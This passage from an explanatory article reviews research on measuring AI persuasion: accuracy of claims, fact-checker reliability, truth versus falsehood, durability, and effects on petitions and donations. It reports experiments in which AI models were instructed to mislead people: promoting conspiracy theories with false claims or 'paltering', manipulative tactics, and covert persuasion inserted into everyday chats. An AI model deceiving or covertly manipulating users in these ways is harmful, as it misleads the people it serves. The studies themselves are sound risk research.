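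To see whether other models had the same problem, Lin and colleagues gave 12 of them the opening text from 400 participants and scored each model's first reply. Pro-Trump replies scored an average of 48.7 points lower than pro-Harris ones. The gap is therefore not limited to one model, but the checker could still be responsible for part of it, because they used the same checker for all 12 models.

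In a test of the checker for political bias, 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans saw 80 AI statements with their accuracy verdicts and rated how much they agreed with the verdicts. On average, they leaned toward agreeing with all 80, though not strongly, with a mean of 4.37 on a six-point scale. This is somewhat reassuring, but the raters saw each verdict before judging it, which may have influenced them.

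Another problem is that the checker sometimes lowered scores for opinions and omissions, which a claim-by-claim method would not count. A message praising Harris's transparency scored 0 because the checker rated it "subjective and heavily biased", but another praising her integrity and honesty scored 100 because the checker found no factual inaccuracies. A pro-Trump message about school choice scored 20, partly because it left out criticism of the policy. These examples are extracts from longer messages, so other passages may have affected the scores.

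The Canadian results are consistent with this. Telling the AI to avoid facts and evidence lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on average, even though messages with fewer facts have fewer that could be wrong. The drop was about 7 points for messages supporting Poilievre and 2 for those supporting Carney. If the checker marks vague praise as inaccurate, and penalizes it more for one side, factual errors don't explain all of the accuracy gap between left and right. Scoring the same messages claim by claim would help settle this.

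### Thresholds, weights and averages

In the Dunmere message, 67% of claims count as accurate at a threshold of 50. The figure falls to 33% at a threshold of 75 and rises to 100% at a threshold of 30. A threshold of 50 is lenient, since a claim that scores 55 counts the same as one that scores 100.

The choice between a threshold and an average made little difference in the *Levers* study. Average scores for the four models in the third experiment ranged from 66 to 82, and the share of claims scoring above 50 ranged from 69% to 89%. The models ranked in the same order on both measures.

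Weighting claims by importance could matter more. The fall in crashes is the main reason to support Dunmere's limit, so a researcher might count that claim three times. The message's average would rise from 70 to

(3 × 100 + 40 + 70) / 5 = 82

If the misleading crash claim gets the stricter score of 30, the same weights would lower the average from 47 to 40. Weighting therefore makes it more important to score the central claim carefully. Someone also has to decide which claims are central, and people may disagree.

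Researchers can average accuracy over claims or over conversations. Suppose one conversation contains 2 claims, both accurate, and another contains 18, of which 9 are accurate. Averaging the two conversations' rates gives 75%, but pooling the claims gives 11 out of 20, or 55%. To compare models, Hackenburg and colleagues averaged over conversations and left out those with no checkable claims. This gives a conversation with few claims as much weight as one with many, so a model looks more accurate than it would with pooled claims if its error rate is higher in conversations with many claims.

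Scores for the same model can also change from one experiment to the next, so comparisons within one experiment are safer. In the second *Levers* experiment, 70% of GPT-4.5's claims were rated accurate, compared with 81% in the third, although both experiments used the same 697 issues. GPT-3.5 was 13 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4.5 in the second experiment, a result that Hackenburg and colleagues call surprising. GPT-3.5's lead would have been less than 2 points against GPT-4.5's score from the third experiment.

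### How reliable the automated checkers are

Both teams compared an AI checker with professional fact-checkers.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 198 messages from GPT-4o | 207 news articles |
| Professionals | 2 | 3 |
| Correlation between the AI's scores and the professionals' average | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Correlation between the professionals | 0.67 | 0.62 |

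The AI's scores matched the professionals' average more closely than the professionals' scores matched each other. This comparison favors the AI, because averaging several people's scores removes some of their individual errors. When Lin and colleagues compared the AI with one professional at a time, the average correlation was 0.69.

The checker did worse on disputed material. Given one article that most of the professionals called true and one that most did not, the checker scored the true one higher 97% of the time if the professionals had been unanimous about both articles, and 79% of the time if they had been split. Guessing would give 50%. Political persuasion probably contains many disputed claims.

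Neither test closely matched the checker's actual task. Lin and colleagues ran their test on news articles, not persuasive messages, and used a different Perplexity model from the one that had scored the US conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues did use persuasive messages, but all of them came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while some of the study's main findings concern newer models.

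They also chose messages whose accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100, which raises the correlation. Evenly spread scores have a standard deviation of about 29. If the scores of ordinary messages had a standard deviation of 15 and the checker's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would be about 0.63 instead of 0.84.

A high correlation doesn't rule out a checker that is too harsh or too lenient with everyone. For a threshold measure, it is more useful to know how many true and false claims the checker passes:

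share rated accurate = (share true × pass rate for true claims) + (share false × pass rate for false claims)

Suppose a checker marks 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones as true. A model whose claims are 80% true then scores 82%, and one whose claims are 60% true scores 69%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy shrinks to 13 points. If the second model's false claims are more plausible and the checker marks half of them as true, that model scores 77%, and the difference shrinks to 5 points.

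A checker is especially likely to pass false claims when it makes the same errors as the persuader. In the *Levers* study, a version of GPT-4o checked claims made by other versions of GPT-4o. This may have raised the score of the August 2024 version, which was the most accurate model in the third experiment. But the March 2025 version scored much lower with the same checker, so coming from the checker's model family didn't guarantee a high score.

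The voter study had a similar overlap. Its US persuader combined GPT-4o with a Perplexity model, and its checker also came from Perplexity. The persuader's first messages averaged 66 for accuracy, compared with 54 when Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4o on its own. The Perplexity model may have supplied better facts, or facts from the same sources the checker later consulted. Scoring a sample with another company's checker would help distinguish these explanations.

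Claims can also be newer than the checker's sources. One AI message said that Harris supported Medicare for All, a policy she had moved away from by her 2024 campaign. The checker found recent reports and scored the statement 25. A checker that relied on older training data could have made the same mistake as the persuader and scored the claim as accurate. Checking claims later can cause the opposite error. The *Levers* conversations began in December 2024 and the checking began in April 2025, so a claim about current policy could have been true when the AI made it but false by the time of the check. Adding the date of the conversation to each claim reduces this risk.

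A checker with live search can fail by finding the wrong evidence or by misreading the right evidence. Researchers can remove much of the first risk by giving it curated evidence, meaning documents that people have selected as relevant and trustworthy. Both teams left the search to the AI, and when they compared its ratings with those of professionals, neither tested the same checker with curated documents or with no evidence. Their correlations therefore reflect search and judgement combined, and don't show how much each contributes to the errors. Curating evidence for 466,769 claims would be impractical, but researchers could do it for a few hundred chosen at random and use the result to estimate the two pass rates.

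Both teams used checkers from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well do better. But the models that write persuasive messages have also improved, and their remaining errors may be harder to find. Each new pairing of persuader and checker therefore needs to be tested against human ratings.

### Why participants can't do the scoring

Participants' ratings are a poor measure of the AI's accuracy, though they would be cheaper to collect than any of the methods above. Most participants can't check the AI's claims during a short survey, and they are least able to judge claims that are new to them. Without feedback, participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues couldn't tell an AI that was always wrong from one that was right half the time.

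In a related question, the *Levers* study asked participants how much they agreed, from 0 to 100, with "I feel like I learned a lot". The table shows what changed in the third experiment when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to argue from information instead of using another strategy.

| Model | Claims rated accurate (percentage points) | Felt they learned a lot (points) | Persuasive effect (points) |
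|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | −5 | +6.9 | +1.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | −10 | +11.2 | +5.0 |
| Grok-3 | −28 | +8.8 | +2.8 |

Participants felt they had learned more from all three models, even though each model's accuracy fell. Grok-3's accuracy fell more than five times as much as GPT-4o's, but participants' sense of having learned rose by a similar amount for both. With the other strategies, Grok-3 was already 16 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o, and participants felt they had learned about the same amount from each.

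People can feel informed by a message without judging it accurate, so asking participants directly whether it was accurate might have worked somewhat better. They would still have had to answer just after hearing one side of the argument, often from an AI that had just changed their minds.

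## Whether people end up closer to the truth

Checking the AI's claims doesn't show whether Nadia's beliefs become more accurate. The AI correctly told her that crashes in Dunmere fell, but she may wrongly conclude that the lower limit caused the fall. The AI also overstated how many neighbouring towns had copied the limit, but this could still lead her to conclude, rightly, that the idea was spreading.

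Researchers therefore measure belief accuracy separately, using statements with known answers. If the truth is 100 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, a simple score is

belief accuracy = 100 − (distance between the rating and the truth)

Suppose 200 people start at 50. An AI argues for a true statement with half of them and for a false statement with the other half, and is equally persuasive with both groups.

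| The AI argues for | Rating before | Rating after | Persuasive effect | Change in belief accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true statement | 50 | 60 | 10 | +10 |
| A false statement | 50 | 60 | 10 | −10 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 10 | 0 |

The AI has a persuasive effect of 10 points and a net accuracy gain of 0. More generally,

net gain = (share of arguments for the truth × effect when arguing for the truth) − (share of arguments for falsehood × effect when arguing for falsehood)

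The truth advantage is how much further an AI moves people when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. If an AI moved people 12 points toward the truth and 8 toward falsehood, its truth advantage would be 4 points, and the net gain would be 2 points if it argued for each equally often. An AI that moved people 10 points in either direction would have no truth advantage, but if it argued for the truth nine times out of ten, the net gain would be 8 points. How often an AI argues for the truth can therefore matter more than whether the truth is easier to argue for.

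### Quizzes with right and wrong answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people in the US took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some questions were trivia, and some paired the right answer with an invented one, such as an Edvard Munch painting called "The Ballet of the Swan". Others asked for a forecast, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks.

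One group of 180 people took the quiz alone. The rest discussed each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. The persuader was randomly assigned to steer them toward the right answer or the wrong one. A follow-up with 559 people used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

Compliance in this table is the share of answers that matched the persuader's side.

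| Persuader | Compliance, steered right | Compliance, steered wrong | Accuracy, steered right | Accuracy, steered wrong | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 75.3% |

DeepSeek's compliance figures cover only the trivia and invented-answer questions. Compliance and accuracy also differ because Liu and colleagues judged forecasts by the recent trend for compliance and by the actual outcome for accuracy.

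People chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. Most of that gap comes from what people already knew, since those who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time. Compared with them, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. Whether Claude had a truth advantage therefore depends on how it is calculated.

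| Measure of Claude's effect | Toward right answers | Toward wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 12.2 | 15.1 |
| Share of the possible change | 41% | 22% |
| Odds of choosing Claude's answer multiply by | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Change in percentage points, without the 12 easiest questions | 15.3 | 10.9 |

People who start at 70.2% correct can gain at most 29.8 points but can lose 70.2, so measuring the change in points favours falsehood, while measuring it as a share of the possible change favours the truth. Odds are probably the fairest measure because they can rise or fall by any factor, and by that measure Claude was about equally good at persuading people towards the truth and towards falsehood. Excluding the questions that over 90% of solo quiz takers got right reverses the result in points.

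Averaged over the two directions, accuracy was 68.8% with Claude, 70.2% with human persuaders, and 70.2% for people who answered alone. The persuaders changed many answers without making people more accurate overall. They did make people more confident, raising average confidence from 66.5% alone to 78.9% with Claude and 75.3% with a human.

Earnings are a worse measure than accuracy in this experiment. Every quiz taker received £5, and the most accurate also received a £10 bonus. The researchers paid 50 of these bonuses among the 708 people who had a persuader and 25 among the 180 who worked alone, so the average bonus was about £0.71 with a persuader, human or AI, and £1.39 without one, however accurate each group was. The bonus also depended on all ten answers, so nobody can divide a person's earnings between the questions where the persuader helped and those where it misled.

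Claude became less effective at misleading people as the quiz went on. Compliance with its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while compliance with its right answers didn't fall significantly. Liu and colleagues suggest that people grew wary after Claude argued against something they already knew. A truth advantage could therefore develop over several conversations even if there is none in the first.

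### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In four experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about. They kept only people who first rated their belief between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. An automated check rated 91% of the theories false, so a rise in belief nearly always made people less accurate.

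| Experiment and model | Rise when the AI argued for the theory | Fall when the AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| 2, ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 3, ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| 4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| 4, Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| 4, Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the difference between the directions was small enough to be due to chance. None of the experiments had a control group, because earlier ones had found almost no change after an unrelated chat. But even a small drift in ratings would affect this comparison, because it adds to the effect in one direction and subtracts from the effect in the other. If ratings had fallen by 1.4 points on their own, as they did in the control group of *Just the Facts*, the real effects in the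 first experiment would be 15.0 and 10.7 points. The results of the first two experiments rule out a large truth advantage in average belief, but not a small advantage for either truth or falsehood.

The AI's effects in the two directions were less evenly balanced for large changes than on average. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing for a theory more often produced a small rise.

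The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2. When instructed to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and average belief fell by 14.0 points.

The accuracy instruction in the third experiment made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but about as good as before at debunking them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really do so, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of the usual size. By rough arithmetic, the failures to promote account for about 3 of the 7 points by which the instruction reduced the overall promotion effect, and weaker persuasion accounts for the other 4.

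The instruction cut the share of false claims in GPT-4o's case for a theory from 22.8% to 5.9%, yet belief still rose. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", or using true statements to mislead. It also happened without the instruction. Among conversations promoting a theory in the second experiment, the quarter with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, close to the overall average of 11.9. In the fourth experiment, 41% of Claude's claims for conspiracy theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's, but Claude raised belief more than Gemini did.

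Trust in AI rose slightly more among people the AI had misled. In the first experiment, it rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for their theory, and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against it. The difference was in the same direction in the second experiment, but chance could explain it (p = .078). Participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so they may have preferred an AI that agreed with them.

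After measuring these effects, the researchers told people that the AI might have lied and had a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebut the AI's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but people misled by a chatbot outside an experiment may not be corrected immediately or told that they were deceived. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because they had learned which answer the researchers considered correct.

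In the fourth experiment, people wrote a pretend social media post before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the proportion of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. When the AI argued for a theory, the proportion who would post in its favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these rises was statistically significant.

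This difference also appeared among people whose rating hadn't moved toward the AI's side, so belief alone doesn't explain it. Participants may have worried about their reputation. A person can think a theory more likely than before and still not want to defend it in public.

### Hearing both sides

Participants in these experiments heard from one persuader at a time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared a single AI adviser with a debate between two AIs. Its 68 human judges assessed claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views.

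Each judge answered true or false and gave a confidence rating. The judge then questioned either one copy of GPT-4o, which argued for a randomly chosen side, or two copies that argued against each other. Both formats lasted three rounds, and the AIs had sources to cite. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after these rounds.

| Judges | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 56.0% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
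| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Everyone | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

The single adviser argued for the truth about half the time and left average accuracy almost unchanged, much like the AI in the invented example. In a debate, one AI always argues for the truth and the other for a falsehood. If they were equally convincing, their effects would cancel out, so the improvement suggests that the truth was easier to defend against an opponent. Judges in a debate also saw more evidence, which could have improved their accuracy by itself.

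Rahman and colleagues report a 10-point advantage for debate in final accuracy. The debate judges started slightly ahead, so the difference in improvement is smaller, at 8.3 points. The advantage was clearest among mainstream judges. Among sceptical judges, it was 4.7 points in final accuracy and could easily be due to chance (p = .2). The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, which makes the results less certain than if each session had involved a different person.

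The researchers also tested whether judges were more confident when they were right. They used the Brier score, which is based on the same squared distance as the earlier formula for paying Nadia:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0. Suppose Nadia thinks her answer has a 70% chance of being right.

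| Probability she reports | Score if right | Score if wrong | Score she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Nadia does best by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Simple distance from the truth isn't proper, because Nadia should expect to be 42 points away if she honestly says 70%, but only 30 points away if she claims to be certain. Researchers who paid people according to that distance would encourage them to exaggerate.

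The judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, where lower is better. Those with a single adviser did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time. Some of them may have used the confidence scale differently, though, for example by choosing 0 instead of 50 to mark a guess.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

In *Truth over falsehood*, Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025) tested messages from people and language models in four experiments with 4,607 participants. Some messages had to use information the writer believed to be true, some had to use information the writer believed to be false, and the rest had no such restriction (PsyPost, *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*). The truthful messages changed belief more, and the false ones often made people believe the claim less.

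People may overestimate how much more often others believe true claims than false ones. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) had 100 students each record one video about a real news story and one about an invented story. The students predicted that viewers would believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones. Viewers believed 56% and 52%, so the gap was 4 percentage points instead of the predicted 16.

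Results on AI persuasion conflict more sharply. GPT-4o was about equally good at promoting and debunking conspiracy theories when it was free to lie, but the COVID-19 advisers were clearly more persuasive when they were right. When an adviser disagreed with a judge, 75% of judges switched if the adviser was right and 51% if it was wrong. Judges who started out wrong may have differed in other ways from those who started out right, so the adviser being right may not explain the whole gap.

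How certain people were at the start could explain some of the disagreement. Someone who is sure of a correct answer probably knows facts that help them resist a false argument. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, and Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage only among people who were already very confident. The COVID-19 results don't fit this explanation well. In the table, a helpful switch is a change from a wrong answer to a right one after talking to a single adviser, and a harmful switch is the reverse.

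| Judge's starting confidence | Helpful switches, among those who began wrong | Harmful switches, among those who began right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | 54% | 41% | 13 percentage points |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 47% | 36% | 11 |
| Strong (70–100%) | 42% | 27% | 15 |

The gap was similar at every level of confidence, so a truth advantage doesn't seem to require people to be sure of themselves.

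The choice of topic matters. Leaving out the 12 easiest quiz questions turned a 3-point advantage for falsehood into a 4-point advantage for the truth. Conspiracy theories that people find partly believable are also likely to have some suggestive facts in their favour, so a dishonest AI would have more evidence to cite for them than for a wrong answer to a trivia question.

The size of the truth advantage also depends on the type of outcome measured. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, the advantage was much larger for what people would post than for what they believed. Differences in topic or starting certainty can't explain this, because the people and theories were the same for both outcomes.

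Freedom to lie is another likely explanation. GPT-4o had almost no truth advantage in the second conspiracy experiment, when it could invent evidence, and an advantage of 6.4 points in the third, when its instructions required accuracy. Claude could also lie in the quiz, whereas the COVID-19 advisers had sources to cite. The comparison between the two conspiracy experiments is only suggestive, because they recruited people separately. Randomly assigning the accuracy instruction within one experiment would be a better test.

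This explanation can also account for the results of Fay and colleagues. A writer who has to use false information is at a disadvantage, while an AI that is free to lie can use whichever mix of true and false claims persuades best. It may not need the false ones, since Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) found in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* that selectively presented facts could be just as persuasive.

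### Questions with no agreed answer

None of these measures work for questions without a correct answer, such as Nadia's original one about speed limits. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an AI's influence with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens give their views and receive balanced briefing materials. They discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, then give their views again.

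The researchers took 65 proposals from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked with one of six AI models, and rated the proposals again. The models acted as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead.

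Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with AI. This association was statistically significant for political proposals (p = .02) and for proposals about chatbots (p = .01), but not among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, although participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that this is a fair standard because it only requires people to agree that a deliberative poll is a good way to form an opinion, even if they disagree about which policies are right. Participants hear opposing views, learn relevant facts and change their minds for reasons they accept. If an AI moves people in similar directions, that is some evidence that its influence is healthy.

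One weakness of a correlation is that it measures only whether the two sets of changes rise and fall together. Here are invented changes in support for three proposals.

| Proposal | Deliberative poll | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More solar power | +0.80 | +0.40 | +1.40 |
| A new tax credit | +0.20 | +0.10 | +1.10 |
| Stricter voting rules | −0.50 | −0.25 | +0.75 |

Both AIs' changes have a correlation of 1 with the poll's. AI A moves people half as far as the poll did, always in the same direction. AI B adds one point to each of A's changes, so it raises support for stricter voting rules, which deliberation lowered. Researchers need to compare the size and direction of the changes as well as the correlation.

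An AI could also score well by lying to people in whichever direction the poll had moved. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar changes don't prove a similar process, and they found one sign of a difference. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't shrink after the AI conversations. They suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, although the study didn't test this.

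The standard has limits. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and their choices can't be completely neutral. All the data come from the US, and the polls' idea of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration.

An AI could even be a better influence than the poll, for instance by giving people an important fact that the briefing materials left out. Scoring the AI by its similarity to the poll would then penalize it for that improvement. Hewitt and colleagues therefore don't recommend training models to match the polls. They suggest investigating each large disagreement, with particular suspicion of any that benefit the company that made the model.

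## Whether the effect lasts and appears in ordinary use

The study paid Nadia to chat with a chatbot, and she gave her second rating a minute after the chat ended. Researchers can't tell from her 15-point move whether she would still answer 50 next month; they need a later survey for that. They also need a record of what she does to learn whether she would sign a petition for the lower limit, and an experiment in everyday chatbot use to learn whether she would ever have discussed speed limits with a chatbot on her own.

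### Asking again months later

To measure persistence, researchers contact both groups again, repeat the original question and calculate the persuasive effect from the new answers. Then

share retained = later effect / immediate effect

The immediate and later effects should be measured in the same people. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in September 2026 by going back to participants who had talked with an AI or an expert human about UK policies. Five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of them rated the policies again.

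Velez and colleagues ran a pilot test on a chatbot service they had built and followed up over six waves of surveys. They instructed the chatbot to praise social media's effect on mental health to some users and to give others a balanced account. They paid users to bring up the subject but did not tell them about the instruction.

| Persuader and topic | Immediate effect | Later effect | Time between | Share retained |
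|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, immigration | 0.36 points (five-point scale) | 0.21 | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Video of a teacher, immigration | 0.35 points (five-point scale) | 0.20 | 5 weeks | 56% |
| Covert chatbot, social media | 0.17 SD | 0.10 | 3 weeks | 58% |
| The same chatbot | 0.17 SD | 0.03 | 9 weeks | 16% |
| Several AI models, UK policies | 12.9 points (0–100) | 1.9 | 5–10 months | 14% |
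| Expert and ordinary humans, UK policies | 7.3 points (0–100) | 0.4 | 5–10 months | 5% |

The immigration results come from the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues. The share of the effect that lasted depended on the outcome measured. For the average of three questions, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained. Its effect on the share of people who supported in-state tuition fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so less than 40% remained.

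AI's remaining effect on views on UK policies is small but probably real, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The remaining human effect could be zero, but its interval reaches 1.9 points, or 26% of the original effect. The results therefore don't establish that AI's effects fade more slowly than human effects. AI's lead over the humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5.

The conspiracy dialogues are the exception, as Costello and colleagues (2024) found no significant fading of the effect after two months. People may hold on to a specific rebuttal of their own theory more easily than to a general case for a policy, and they may meet fewer counterarguments afterwards. But nobody followed those participants for ten months, so the shorter follow-up could explain some of the contrast.

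Follow-up surveys also lose people. Only 3,412 of the 5,198 participants in the immigration experiment came back, and they may differ from those who didn't. Suppose that a month after Nadia's study, half of the 100 people in the AI group still have a 10-point rise and the other half are back where they started. The true lasting effect is 5 points. If 45 people from the first half answer the follow-up and only 25 from the second, the average rise among those 70 people is

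(45 × 10 + 25 × 0) / 70 = 6.4 points

If 70 of the 100 people in the control group also return, with no change in their views, the estimated effect is 6.4 points, which is too high even though both groups returned at the same rate.

Hackenburg and colleagues found similar return rates after AI and human conversations. AI's lead remained when they calculated bounds, as they had for dropout, and when they reweighted the results, giving more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones. For example, if young people return at half the rate of old people, each young person who returns can count twice. Reweighting corrects only for traits the researchers measured, and they can't measure whether a missing person's new opinion lasted.

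### From ratings to signatures and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes two experiments in which AI models asked people to sign real UK petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as signing only if they submitted their name and email address on a separate site. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with an unrelated chat.

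Instructing the AI to argue from facts about the issue worked well on opinions but was a poor choice for getting signatures. In the second experiment, it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies, while an AI that could combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.18 across the eight strategies and 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment.

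Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With eight points, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, and with 15 points, a correlation of 0.05 has one from about −0.5 to 0.55. The effects on signing also varied little, which makes any relationship hard to detect. Stronger evidence is that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

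In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much 2,888 people donated to charity. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, or had an unrelated chat, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

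| | Extra donation compared with unrelated chat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| AI's lead | 14.7p | 11.3p to 18.1p |

AI raised more than three times as much extra money as the canvassers. That multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be 2p or 11p, so AI's 14.7p lead is safer to quote. The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with AI, and those donors also gave more. The amounts are harder to compare, because donors in the AI group include people whom a canvasser would not have persuaded to donate at all.

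About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect of either persuader. This may not matter to a charity, because it keeps the original donation even if the donor's enthusiasm fades.

Akbulut and colleagues measured both beliefs and behaviour on three topics. Some participants talked with a Gemini model instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Others read one-sided cards. Afterwards, everyone could take a small practical step and commit some of their bonus. Participants didn't yet know that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious. In this table, the first percentage is for the cards and the second is for the manipulative AI. "Changed sides" covers only people who had started on the other side.

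| Topic | Changed sides | Practical step | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% → 49% | Sign a petition: 34% → 40% | Donate: 12% → 15% (not significant) |
| Investing | 35% → 65% | See an adviser: 17% → 20% (not significant) | Invest the bonus: 52% → 62% |
| Supplements | 46% → 55% | See an adviser: 20% → 21% (not significant) | Buy a trial: 10% → 11% (not significant) |

Participants' beliefs changed on all three topics, but their behaviour did not follow the same pattern. One kind of behaviour changed on the first topic, another kind changed on the second, and neither changed on the third. Results also differed by country. Participants in India strengthened their existing beliefs less often than participants elsewhere on policy and health, but committed themselves to action more often.

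The petition result partly repeats the belief result. Participants saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures for the persuader's side. An AI that persuades more people will therefore collect more signatures even if it doesn't make anyone more willing to sign. If everyone who started on the persuader's side stayed there, 77% of the AI group and 69% of the card group ended up on that side, and 52% and 49% of those supporters, respectively, signed. By this rough arithmetic, about 4 of the 7 extra percentage points in the AI group's signature rate came from having more supporters.

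Another version of the AI had the same goal but was not told to manipulate people. On public policy, 9% of its replies contained manipulative tactics, compared with 30% for the version that was, but the two versions had similar effects on beliefs and behaviour. Counting tactics in a transcript therefore can't replace measuring what people do.

### Eight weeks of everyday chats

Researchers arranged all of these participants' conversations. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues let people choose what to talk about. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. After giving people four weeks to get used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

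| Group | People | For eight weeks | In the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Chatbot that argues against their view of universal basic income | Unrelated chat |
| Open | 632 | Ordinary chatbot | One openly persuasive chat about basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary chatbot | Unrelated chat |

The model had a covert instruction to watch for mentions of jobs, money, taxes or automation, and then add a sentence or two supporting its side. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the addition fitted naturally. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

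In the final survey, 81% of each group answered three questions about basic income before and after the chat. The researchers measured the covert effect from the answers before the chat and the open effect from the answers after it.

| | Covert arguments over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in SD units (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Effect on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
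| Effect on a yes-or-no vote (95% interval) | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It was statistically significant in the planned test, which looked only for movement toward the AI's side (p = .025), but the yes-or-no result was not significant, and seven weekly surveys during the study detected no effect.

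The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested questions about money, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

### Assignment and exposure

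The 0.034 SD is an effect of assignment, which researchers call an intent-to-treat effect. It is the average over everyone in the covert group, including the 40% who never met the topic. If the covert instruction had no effect on those people, then

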